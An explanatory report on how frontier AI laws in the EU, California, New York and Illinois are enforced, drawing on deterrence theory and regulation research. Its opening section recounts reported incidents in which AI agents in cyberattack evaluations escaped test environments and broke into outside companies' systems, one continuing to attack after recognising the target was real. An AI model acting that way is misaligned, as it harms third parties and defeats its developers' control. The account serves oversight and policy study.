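# Enforcing Rules on Frontier AI Models: Who Does It, What They Need, and How Far Compliance Can Be Secured Without Punishment

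## What there is to enforce, and what enforcement without punishment means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that put duties on developers, the companies that train these models. Developers must explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe, document their models and tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Enforcement means making sure they do. Much of this work is reading reports, asking questions, checking the answers and getting faults fixed, rather than imposing fines. How far it can succeed without punishment is unsettled for frontier AI, partly because the laws are so new that they had their first real test in July 2026.

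### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each step, in a test environment that should have had no open connection to the internet. They got out of that environment and, between about 10 and 12 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general later alleged that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

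Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had found an autonomous AI system at work in its network, had more than 17,000 logged events to go through, and did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. Its staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. A week later the company added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services.

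OpenAI published the fuller account on 26 August, the same day that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and disclosed that one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not recognise the significance of what the agents were doing, and the tests resumed.

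OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to review its own records. Its staff started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the following day had found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic described the cause as mostly operational, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet while the models had been told that they were not.

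The incidents came at an awkward time for enforcement. California's law had applied since January. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Illinois's governor had signed that state's law on 7 July, days before the break-in, but it and New York's law don't take effect until 2027. It is also unclear whether the companies had to report the incidents. The EU has since begun an inquiry, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

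### The duties now on the books

The three state laws follow one template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they reserve the heavier duties for "large" developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

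The EU AI Act uses a different category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it has no revenue test. Much of the detail is in a code of practice that developers can choose whether to sign.

Five kinds of duty recur. A safety framework is a published document that explains how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A transparency report accompanies a new model and describes its intended uses; large developers must also include a summary of the risk assessments. An incident report goes to a public authority. In an outside audit, an independent party checks whether the developer has complied. Whistleblower protection covers employees who raise concerns.

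| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks; written framework under the voluntary code | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
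| Transparency report | Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | Public, by each model's release | Public, by each model's release | Public, by each model's release |
| Incident report | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None in the Act | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Through a separate EU directive | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
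| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with parts from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California entries follow the copy of the statute in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the New York entries follow the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For Illinois, the framework's start date comes from the enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, and the penalties come from a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The 72-hour deadline comes from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General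 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The audit row may change. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, a New York legislator introduced *A. 11636* (2026), a State Assembly bill that would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year.

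The maximum penalties differ more than the duties do. California counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the state's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, although penalties for several violations would add up. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

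### Four jobs

Enforcing any of these duties involves four tasks: setting the standard, finding out what happened, judging it, and responding. A single agency could do all four, but in frontier AI, companies, auditors, state offices and courts share them. Punishment is directly involved only in responding.

In the American laws, at least, developers largely set the standard themselves. California's statute lists ten subjects that a safety framework has to address, from the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous to the security of unreleased models, but it fixes no level of acceptable risk. It makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework, though the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This liability creates a slightly perverse incentive to make vague promises, because it is easier to catch a company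 breaking precise and demanding ones. New York's legislators seem to have seen the problem, since their law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them only to describe how they approach it.

Finding out what happened is probably the hardest of the four. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Both requirements depend on the developer knowing what its models have done and reporting it. In one case in July, the victim discovered what had happened. In the other, evidence of break-ins going back to April went unnoticed in Anthropic's records until somebody had a reason to search them. A regulator relying on victims' complaints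 would have heard nothing from the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach.

Judging means deciding whether the facts amount to a breach and how serious it is. The July cases show why this requires looking at more than the damage. Both companies' models entered other people's systems without permission, but OpenAI's defeated the barriers around them, while Anthropic's went through a connection that nobody had closed. Anthropic argues that its case was closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, but it is an interested party, and it conceded that one model kept attacking after recognising that the target was real. Someone independent has to weigh such arguments. In California and New York, the attorney general brings a civil action and a court decides. Under the Illinois Senate's text, an outside auditor gives a first opinion on whether the developer has "substantially complied".

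### Three kinds of response

Once a regulator or court has found a fault, it can help the company, order it to do something, or penalise it.

A facilitative measure is advice, dialogue, help or extra time that makes it easier for a company to comply. The Illinois audit is partly facilitative. If auditors find material deviations from the law, their report must include any recommendations they have for improving the developer's policies and processes, and the recommendations themselves carry no fine.

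A corrective measure is a binding instruction to fix a problem or stop an activity, such as the injunctions California is seeking in its lawsuit against OpenAI. A punitive measure penalises a past breach. California is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK.

These measures overlap in places. California also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct. Like a fine, this responds to past conduct, but it aims, at least in principle, to remove a gain rather than add a penalty. Corrective measures can also be severe. A developer that just passes California's revenue test and earns all of its money from one model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so an order to withdraw that model would cost it more in a single day than the state's maximum penalty for one violation. Such a company might well prefer the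 fine. A regime that gave up fines but kept strong powers to issue orders could therefore still frighten developers a good deal, and anyone who proposes to do without punishment has to say what happens to the orders.

### Three meanings of "without punitive action"

People who favour enforcement without punitive action can have quite different arrangements in mind.

Enforcement without punishment can mean a law with no penalties. Companies have duties, and regulators may check on them, but compliance depends on conscience, reputation, customers or advice. Voluntary safety frameworks came close to this before 2026. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Because the legislators were justifying their own bill, their findings are weak evidence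 of how well the voluntary system worked.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold and failed to report an incident would break the law without owing anything under the penalty section. It could still face penalties under other laws, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, and California's general law on unfair competition covers unlawful business practices and carries its own penalties. This makes it difficult to write a duty that is wholly free of penalties without also changing other laws.

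Another approach, known as responsive regulation, keeps penalties in the law but holds them in reserve. The regulator starts with questions and persuasion and moves to harsher measures only if those fail. All four laws allow this, since they set maximum penalties but no minimum, and an attorney general can choose not to sue. The EU had to work in a similar way between August 2025 and August 2026, when developers had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them. But everyone knew when fines would become possible, so that year is poor evidence of how developers behave when no fine is coming.

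The remaining arrangement is an amnesty, under which a company escapes the penalty for a problem only if it discloses the problem promptly and in good faith, and fixes it. Neither California's statute nor New York's contains such a rule. Both excuse a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but that doesn't protect a developer from liability for an incident it reports. Both also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which limits embarrassment but does not reduce liability. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies in part on the company's own statement to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

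Anthropic said it was approaching its repairs in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", an engineering practice in which staff reconstruct a failure without looking for a culprit, because people who expect blame tend to leave things out. An amnesty would apply the same reasoning to what a company tells the state. But a developer could then take risks freely and confess afterwards, so much depends on what counts as repair and which breaches are too serious to forgive.

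Evidence for one of these arrangements does not carry over to the others. An amnesty helps a company only if it would otherwise face a penalty, and persuasion by a regulator who can impose a fine differs from persuasion by one who cannot. If pilots or power-plant operators report their mistakes more readily under an amnesty, that is a reason to offer developers one, but it does not support a law without penalties, because pilots who kept quiet could still lose their licences.

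## Why companies comply: penalties, persuasion and sanctions held in reserve

A company tempted to break a rule can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the paper that founded the modern economic study of law enforcement, treats this choice much like any other economic decision. The expected loss is the chance of being caught and penalised, p, multiplied by the size of the penalty, F. A company that cares only about money therefore breaks the rule when its gain, G, is larger than p × F.

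Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could save $200 million by skipping a safeguard. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would cost it $1.5 billion, so skipping the safeguard pays only if the chance of that fine is below about 13% (200/1,500). California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to be caught for one violation would still come out $199 million ahead. The state would have to prove 200 separate violations to cancel the gain. New York, where each violation after the first can cost up to $3 million, would have to prove 68.

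The 13% figure assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. If the developer expected half the maximum, the break-even chance would double to about 27%. If a regulator could impose the maximum and also take away the $200 million saving, the break-even chance would fall to about 12%.

In this model, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. Raising fines costs little and hiring inspectors costs a lot, so the model seems to imply that regulators should set enormous fines, which they would rarely have to impose. The most basic of several problems with this approach is that companies may not have enough money to pay such fines.

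### Harm too large to pay for

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled how this affects accidents. If a company could cause more harm than its assets and insurance would cover, it stands to lose only what it has, and it has no financial reason to guard against the rest.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would benefit society overall but cost the developer more than it saved. Raising the damages to $10 trillion wouldn't change the developer's incentive, since it already couldn't pay $1 trillion.

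*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favors letting them choose their own precautions and holding them liable for the results. But they couldn't pay for the worst outcomes, and victims might never learn which model had harmed them, and both of these problems favor safety rules. The working-paper version (Shavell, 1983) concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to be directly constrained.

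Fines can still be useful here if regulators impose them for skipping the safeguard, before a catastrophe happens. The imaginary developer with a $50 billion turnover could pay a $1.5 billion fine, so the threat of one would give it a reason to comply. Any penalty that comes only after a catastrophe fails, so prevention has to come first for catastrophic risks. A regulator therefore has to be able to spot a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong.

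### The enforcement pyramid

The deterrence model also predicts more law-breaking than regulators generally see. In a study of paper mills, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) called this a puzzle of "excessive" compliance, because most firms seem to comply even though penalties are limited. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, had a rough explanation, which Scholz (1984) recounts in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. Bowles guessed that about 20% of firms would comply with any rule, about 5% would always disobey, and the remaining 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing.

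If Bowles was even roughly right, treating every firm alike is a mistake. Strict enforcement against everyone wastes effort on firms that would have complied anyway, and may antagonise them. Persuasion alone does nothing about the 5%, which the other firms will eventually notice.

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) offers a way to treat firms differently without knowing in advance which kind they are. The regulator works up an "enforcement pyramid" that starts with persuasion and continues through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. The layers get narrower because the regulator should need each one less often than the one below. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* describes the model as always beginning at the bottom, with discussion that appeals to a sense of social responsibility. The regulator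 moves up if the company doesn't respond, and back down if the company then starts to cooperate.

The sanctions at the top of the pyramid matter even if the regulator never uses them. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, argued that regulators can rely on gentle persuasion when they have severe sanctions available, and that a hierarchy of lesser sanctions is also crucial. Without lesser sanctions, an agency has no credible threat against ordinary breaches, because nobody believes it will close a company over a late report.

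If a frontier AI regulator could only impose a $1 million penalty or order a company to withdraw a model, its enforcement pyramid would have a large gap between mild and severe sanctions. Officials might hesitate to order the withdrawal of a popular model because it would disrupt so many customers.

### The regulator and the firm as repeated players

Scholz used a repeated game between one firm and one agency to explain how persuasion could work even on a company that cares only about money. In each round, the firm either complies or evades, and the agency either cooperates, with flexible rules and light inspection, or enforces every rule strictly.

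Scholz drew on two pollution cases in California. In one, a firm and an agency agreed on changes to the production process that cut emissions further, and more cheaply, than the scrubber that the law required. In the other, a similar rule led to years of litigation, after which the firm installed the smallest scrubber it could get away with. Scholz filled in the remaining outcomes with hypothetical numbers:

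| | Agency cooperates | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Evading is cheaper for the firm whatever the agency does, and strict enforcement cuts more pollution whether or not the firm evades. So the firm evades and the agency enforces strictly. The firm pays $3 million and pollution falls by 75 tons, although both sides would have preferred $2 million and 100 tons.

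The result can change when the firm and the agency meet repeatedly. Call the firm's payoff T (temptation) when it evades a cooperative agency, R (reward) when both cooperate, and P (punishment) when it evades and the agency is strict. Let δ be the weight the firm gives to the next round compared with this one, which combines the ordinary discount on future money with the chance that there will be a next round.

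Suppose that the agency follows a "trigger strategy", cooperating until it catches the firm evading and then enforcing strictly for ever. A firm that always complies receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A firm that evades receives T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as evading when the first sum is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

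δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The firm cooperates if it values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more today. Scholz's pollution figures also give 0.5. A typical company of the time discounted future money by about 20% a year. If each round lasts a year, its δ is about 0.8, so it would comply even without a sense of civic duty.

The trigger strategy gives a blacklisted firm no reason to improve. Scholz preferred "tit for tat", in which the agency starts by cooperating and then copies the firm's previous move, much like moving up and down the pyramid. Because the agency cooperates again once the firm complies, a firm might try alternating between evasion and compliance. To deter this, δ must also be at least (T − R) / (R − S), where S is the payoff of a firm that complies and gets strict enforcement anyway. For the pollution figures,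 this threshold is again 0.5.

In a second hypothetical example, about workplace safety, the threshold starts at 0.67. It falls to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms reach the same goal by methods that cost 10% less, or to 0.24 if the agency adds penalties but goes easier on cooperative firms. The second figure depends only on the discounts for good behaviour, not on the size of the basic penalty. A higher maximum fine would therefore encourage cooperation only if the regulator used it to widen the gap between how it treats cooperative and evasive developers.

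### How well the game fits frontier AI

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator can get to know each one and remember how it behaved, which ought to make cooperative enforcement easier. Scholz noted that the US workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, had 1,515 sites per inspector, while a more cooperative food-safety division had 77.

But in Scholz's model, a small group of firms can also jointly offer to comply at a lower level, and the agency may accept if the alternative is to fight all of them at once. Scholz thought this most likely when a single-industry agency faces a well-organised industry. Political pressure can also reduce compliance. If an agency gains so much political support from cooperating that it cooperates whatever the firms do, the firms' best response is to evade in every round.

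Fast model releases make timing harder for the agency. Scholz treated a round as lasting until the agency is reasonably certain what the firm did. If that takes two years instead of one, the discount factor δ falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and if it takes a little more than three years, δ falls below 0.5. A developer could release several models in that time. Still, slow detection alone would not make cooperation with a patient company break down.

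Impatience is probably the bigger problem. A developer might believe that the next model will decide who wins the market, or that it will run out of money if it falls behind. If it thought there was only a 50% chance that its relationship with the regulator would still matter in a year, δ would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and it would evade. Scholz similarly argued that firms close to bankruptcy care little about future rewards. Expected changes in the law also weaken cooperation, because a firm that thinks it will soon no longer benefit from cooperating has a reason to stop early.

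Irreversible harm poses a separate problem for tit for tat. The condition for cooperation includes only the firm's own payoffs, not the harm to everyone else. The agency must also lose one round to each evader before it retaliates, which in the pollution example means a year in which emissions fall by 50 tons instead of 100. When a single lost round could be catastrophic, the agency needs to check the most dangerous steps before a developer takes them.

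Checking everybody, however, weakens the incentive to cooperate, because light supervision is one of the rewards for cooperating. In the workplace safety example, better monitoring of compliant firms, which costs each of them another $150, raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.92. This is an argument for concentrating advance checks on the few decisions that could cause irreversible harm and leaving other problems, such as late or incomplete reports, to persuasion and escalation.

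### What happened when researchers tested these ideas

*The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, a commentary on the research, concludes that companies respond less to legal threats than the classic model of deterrence suggests. Under that model, companies should be unusually easy to deter, because they exist to make money and their executives have status, income and reputations to lose.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Australian nursing homes. After a series of scandals over neglect, the federal government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987 and sent teams to inspect the homes against them. Threats of punishment should have been as likely to work on these homes as on any organisation, because they had about 40 employees on average and most of their directors had the final say on important decisions.

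For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the directors of 410 nursing homes. They asked how likely the government was to find out if a home kept failing six standards, how likely each sanction would then be, and how much it would hurt. They compared the answers with the directors' own reports of compliance and with the official ratings. Directors who thought detection was likely tended to run more compliant homes, although this result held only in part. The perceived likelihood and severity of sanctions made no difference to compliance. Deterrence also worked no better on owners than on employed managers, or on for-profit homes than on non-profit ones.

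*Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), a later analysis that followed the homes over time, again found only partial support for the effect of detection. This counts against the simplest version of Becker's model, in which more likely and larger penalties both improve compliance. But every home was subject to the same federal sanctions, the harshest of which was the loss of all federal funding. The study compared directors who held different beliefs about these sanctions, so its results don't show how the homes would have behaved without any.

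The inspectors' attitudes also seem to have mattered. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* divided the inspection teams into three groups. Homes improved significantly when visited by teams that believed in reintegrative shaming, which means expressing clear disapproval of a breach while still treating the managers as people who could put it right. Homes visited by teams that stigmatised offenders got worse by about the same amount, and those visited by tolerant, understanding teams fell in between. The benefit of reintegrative shaming appeared only where the home and the inspectors depended on each other. This evidence suggests that persuasion works better when the regulator is open about its disapproval.

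The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are also more willing to obey the law when they think the authorities treat them fairly, even if a decision goes against them. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested whether this also applies to organisations. They studied 341 of the nursing homes that had a second inspection, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first, and measured six aspects of fairness, including consistency, impartiality and the chance to correct mistakes. Of these, only the director's sense of having had some influence over the process predicted better compliance.

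Even that result is uncertain, because the directors answered most of the fairness questions after the second inspection, and those whose homes had done well may have remembered the process more kindly. A Canberra experiment on drink-driving offers some support for Tyler's idea among individual offenders. *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism* compared ordinary prosecution with conferences meant to repair the harm. Neither reduced reoffending more overall, but both seemed to reduce it when offenders felt fairly treated and came to see the law as more legitimate. An AI regulator could apply this fairly cheaply by hearing a developer's side before deciding and explaining how it had taken the arguments into account.

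The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (which includes inspections) and combinations of these. Only the combinations consistently deterred both individuals and companies, which the paper interprets as support for mixed strategies, including responsive regulation.

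The numbers are less impressive than this conclusion might suggest. An earlier review by the same team, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, gave these average correlations for companies, where a positive number means less offending:

| Approach | Results pooled | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
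| Regulatory policy | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several approaches combined | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combined approach has a statistically significant effect, but its confidence interval overlaps almost entirely with the one for punitive sanctions. The figures therefore don't show that a mixture works better than penalties alone, or that penalties fail. A correlation of 0.114 also accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

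The results for regulatory policy also depend on the method. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, while the 18 correlations in the table point slightly in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that agencies inspect and punish the worst companies most, which makes enforcement look useless or even harmful in data from a single point in time. Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that most of the studies could not establish whether enforcement or the companies' conduct came first. The team later warned in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) that pooling studies is problematic in a field that defines its subject so loosely.

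### Does persuasion need a threat behind it?

A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still argue that persuasion works only because companies know they will be penalised if they ignore it. Scholars of international treaties debate much the same question about states. The repeated game supports the sceptic, since a self-interested firm has no reason to cooperate with an agency that will never retaliate. Bowles's estimate does too, since it implies that three-quarters of firms decide whether to comply based on what happens to the worst offenders.

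The nursing home studies don't refute this. Directors may have paid little attention to the exact odds of a sanction because they already assumed that serious neglect would bring one. The studies do suggest that once sanctions exist, making them harsher may achieve less than making detection more likely or handling inspections better.

Very heavy sanctions also give companies more reason to hide things, which is a strong argument against relying on them. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, points to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms have made themselves harder for environmental inspectors to examine. Companies then partly control their chance of being caught, so Becker's calculation can go wrong.

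The developer in the earlier example could save $200 million by breaking the rule. If it has a 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, its expected penalty is $300 million, so it complies. If the fine doubles to $3 billion, the developer might respond by keeping fewer records and restricting what its staff write down. If this cuts the chance of detection to 6%, the expected penalty falls to $180 million and breaking the rule becomes profitable.

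Fines can also hurt the wrong people. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home association, who said that homes which resented a fine would take the money from food or medical supplies rather than profits. As an industry lobbyist, the speaker had an interest in lower fines, but the risk is real. A developer could likewise pay a fine out of its safety budget unless the regulator also ordered it to fix the problem.

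Concealment is an especially serious danger in frontier AI because developers hold so much of the evidence in their own records. Anthropic searched its records in July, but a company that expected a ruinous fine for whatever it found would have a reason not to. A regulator could counter this by reserving its heaviest penalties for hiding or destroying evidence and treating promptly reported mistakes more leniently, which would also widen the gap that Scholz's model depends on. But the threat would be credible only if the regulator could discover concealment without relying on the developer to reveal it.

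## Which public bodies have authority over frontier models

To find out what a developer is hiding, a regulator needs the legal power to investigate and staff who can understand what they find. It also needs independence, both from the few companies it supervises and from politicians who might want to favour or punish them. Finally, it needs access to classified information, because how much a model would help a hacker or a weapons maker depends partly on what attackers can already do, which governments tend to keep secret. None of the bodies that now oversee frontier models is strong in all four areas.

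### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office probably has the broadest powers over frontier models that any Western legislature has granted. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as escalating. The office can demand documents and information. If these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, and request access to it, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request or refuses access can be fined even if its model turns out to be safe.

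The series fills much of the gap between a modest fine and a forced withdrawal. If a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission enforces these rules for the whole EU. Christoph contrasts this with data protection, where 27 national authorities share the work and some have been criticized for having too few resources and making inconsistent decisions. National authorities still supervise many AI systems, the products that companies build on a model. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, moved part of that work to the Commission's AI Office. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive authority over systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large online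 platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. If an unrelated company builds a recruitment tool on one of those models, a national authority supervises the tool.

The office also receives reports of serious incidents involving the systems under its exclusive authority. The amendments clarify its powers to inspect on site and remotely, and let it recover its costs once it has established a breach. Some of this new authority won't matter much for a while, because the same package postponed most duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The dates for duties on general-purpose models did not change.

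The office does less well on the other tests. Its unit for the most capable models is small, and Christoph considers the pool of qualified outside evaluators smaller still. The office is also part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States and wants Europe to build more AI of its own, so politics could make it more lenient or more severe when deciding whether to fine an American developer. A scientific panel of independent experts provides a partial check because it can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert about a systemic risk. The office can get secrets from a company's documents, but it has no intelligence service. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the office would depend on them to learn which capabilities attackers lack.

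### State offices and attorneys general

California divides the work between two offices that existed long before frontier AI. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, collects the developers' reports but cannot impose penalties. The attorney general can sue, but a developer does not have to change anything unless a judge agrees.

New York also splits the work, but gives the office that collects reports some enforcement power, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). That office, DIGIT, is new and sits in the Department of Financial Services. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. DIGIT will oversee incident reporting and can impose civil penalties for certain failures to disclose information or to pay the assessments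 that fund state oversight. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit, ASSET, to bring lawsuits under the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. James has chosen its leader but is still hiring.

DIGIT's parent department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience watching the same companies year after year. This is closer to the repeated game in Scholz's model than an occasional lawsuit is. Until the law takes effect, nobody will know whether the department can judge an AI model.

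Illinois relies more heavily on private auditors, who will do much of the routine checking from 2028.

Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, which makes these officials somewhat independent of both the governor and the industry. Elections may also give them a reason to favor cases against famous defendants over cases about serious but dull faults in a safety framework. In California and New York, officials can't block a release without going to court, and state offices don't normally see the classified intelligence that would help them decide whether to seek a court order.

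### What the federal government can already do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after their release. But those agreements covered only some frontier developers and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI can't compel access if a company refuses, and it can't impose fines, order fixes or delay a release.

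The centre's position is also insecure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

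President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

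Developers can stay out of the early-access scheme, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that they can't opt out of the NSA's assessments, and that the government may or may not share the results with them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) added that a developer can do little to challenge a designation when the evidence is classified and the order sets no standard for it.

The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian regulator, and it has access to the intelligence. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen would fall outside it unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service found that the voluntary scheme could also miss something if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

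Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took much stronger action under a different law. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the events. On 12 June the department used a rarely invoked export-control power to direct Anthropic to immediately suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. It had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

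The federal government can therefore take a frontier model off the market within a day, even though Congress has never passed a law about frontier models. It gave no public reasons when it did so to Anthropic. Senator Warner of Virginia and four other Democrats asked the administration which legal powers it planned to use in future and how a company could reply or appeal. Nobody fined Anthropic, but for 18 days it could not offer one of its main products normally.

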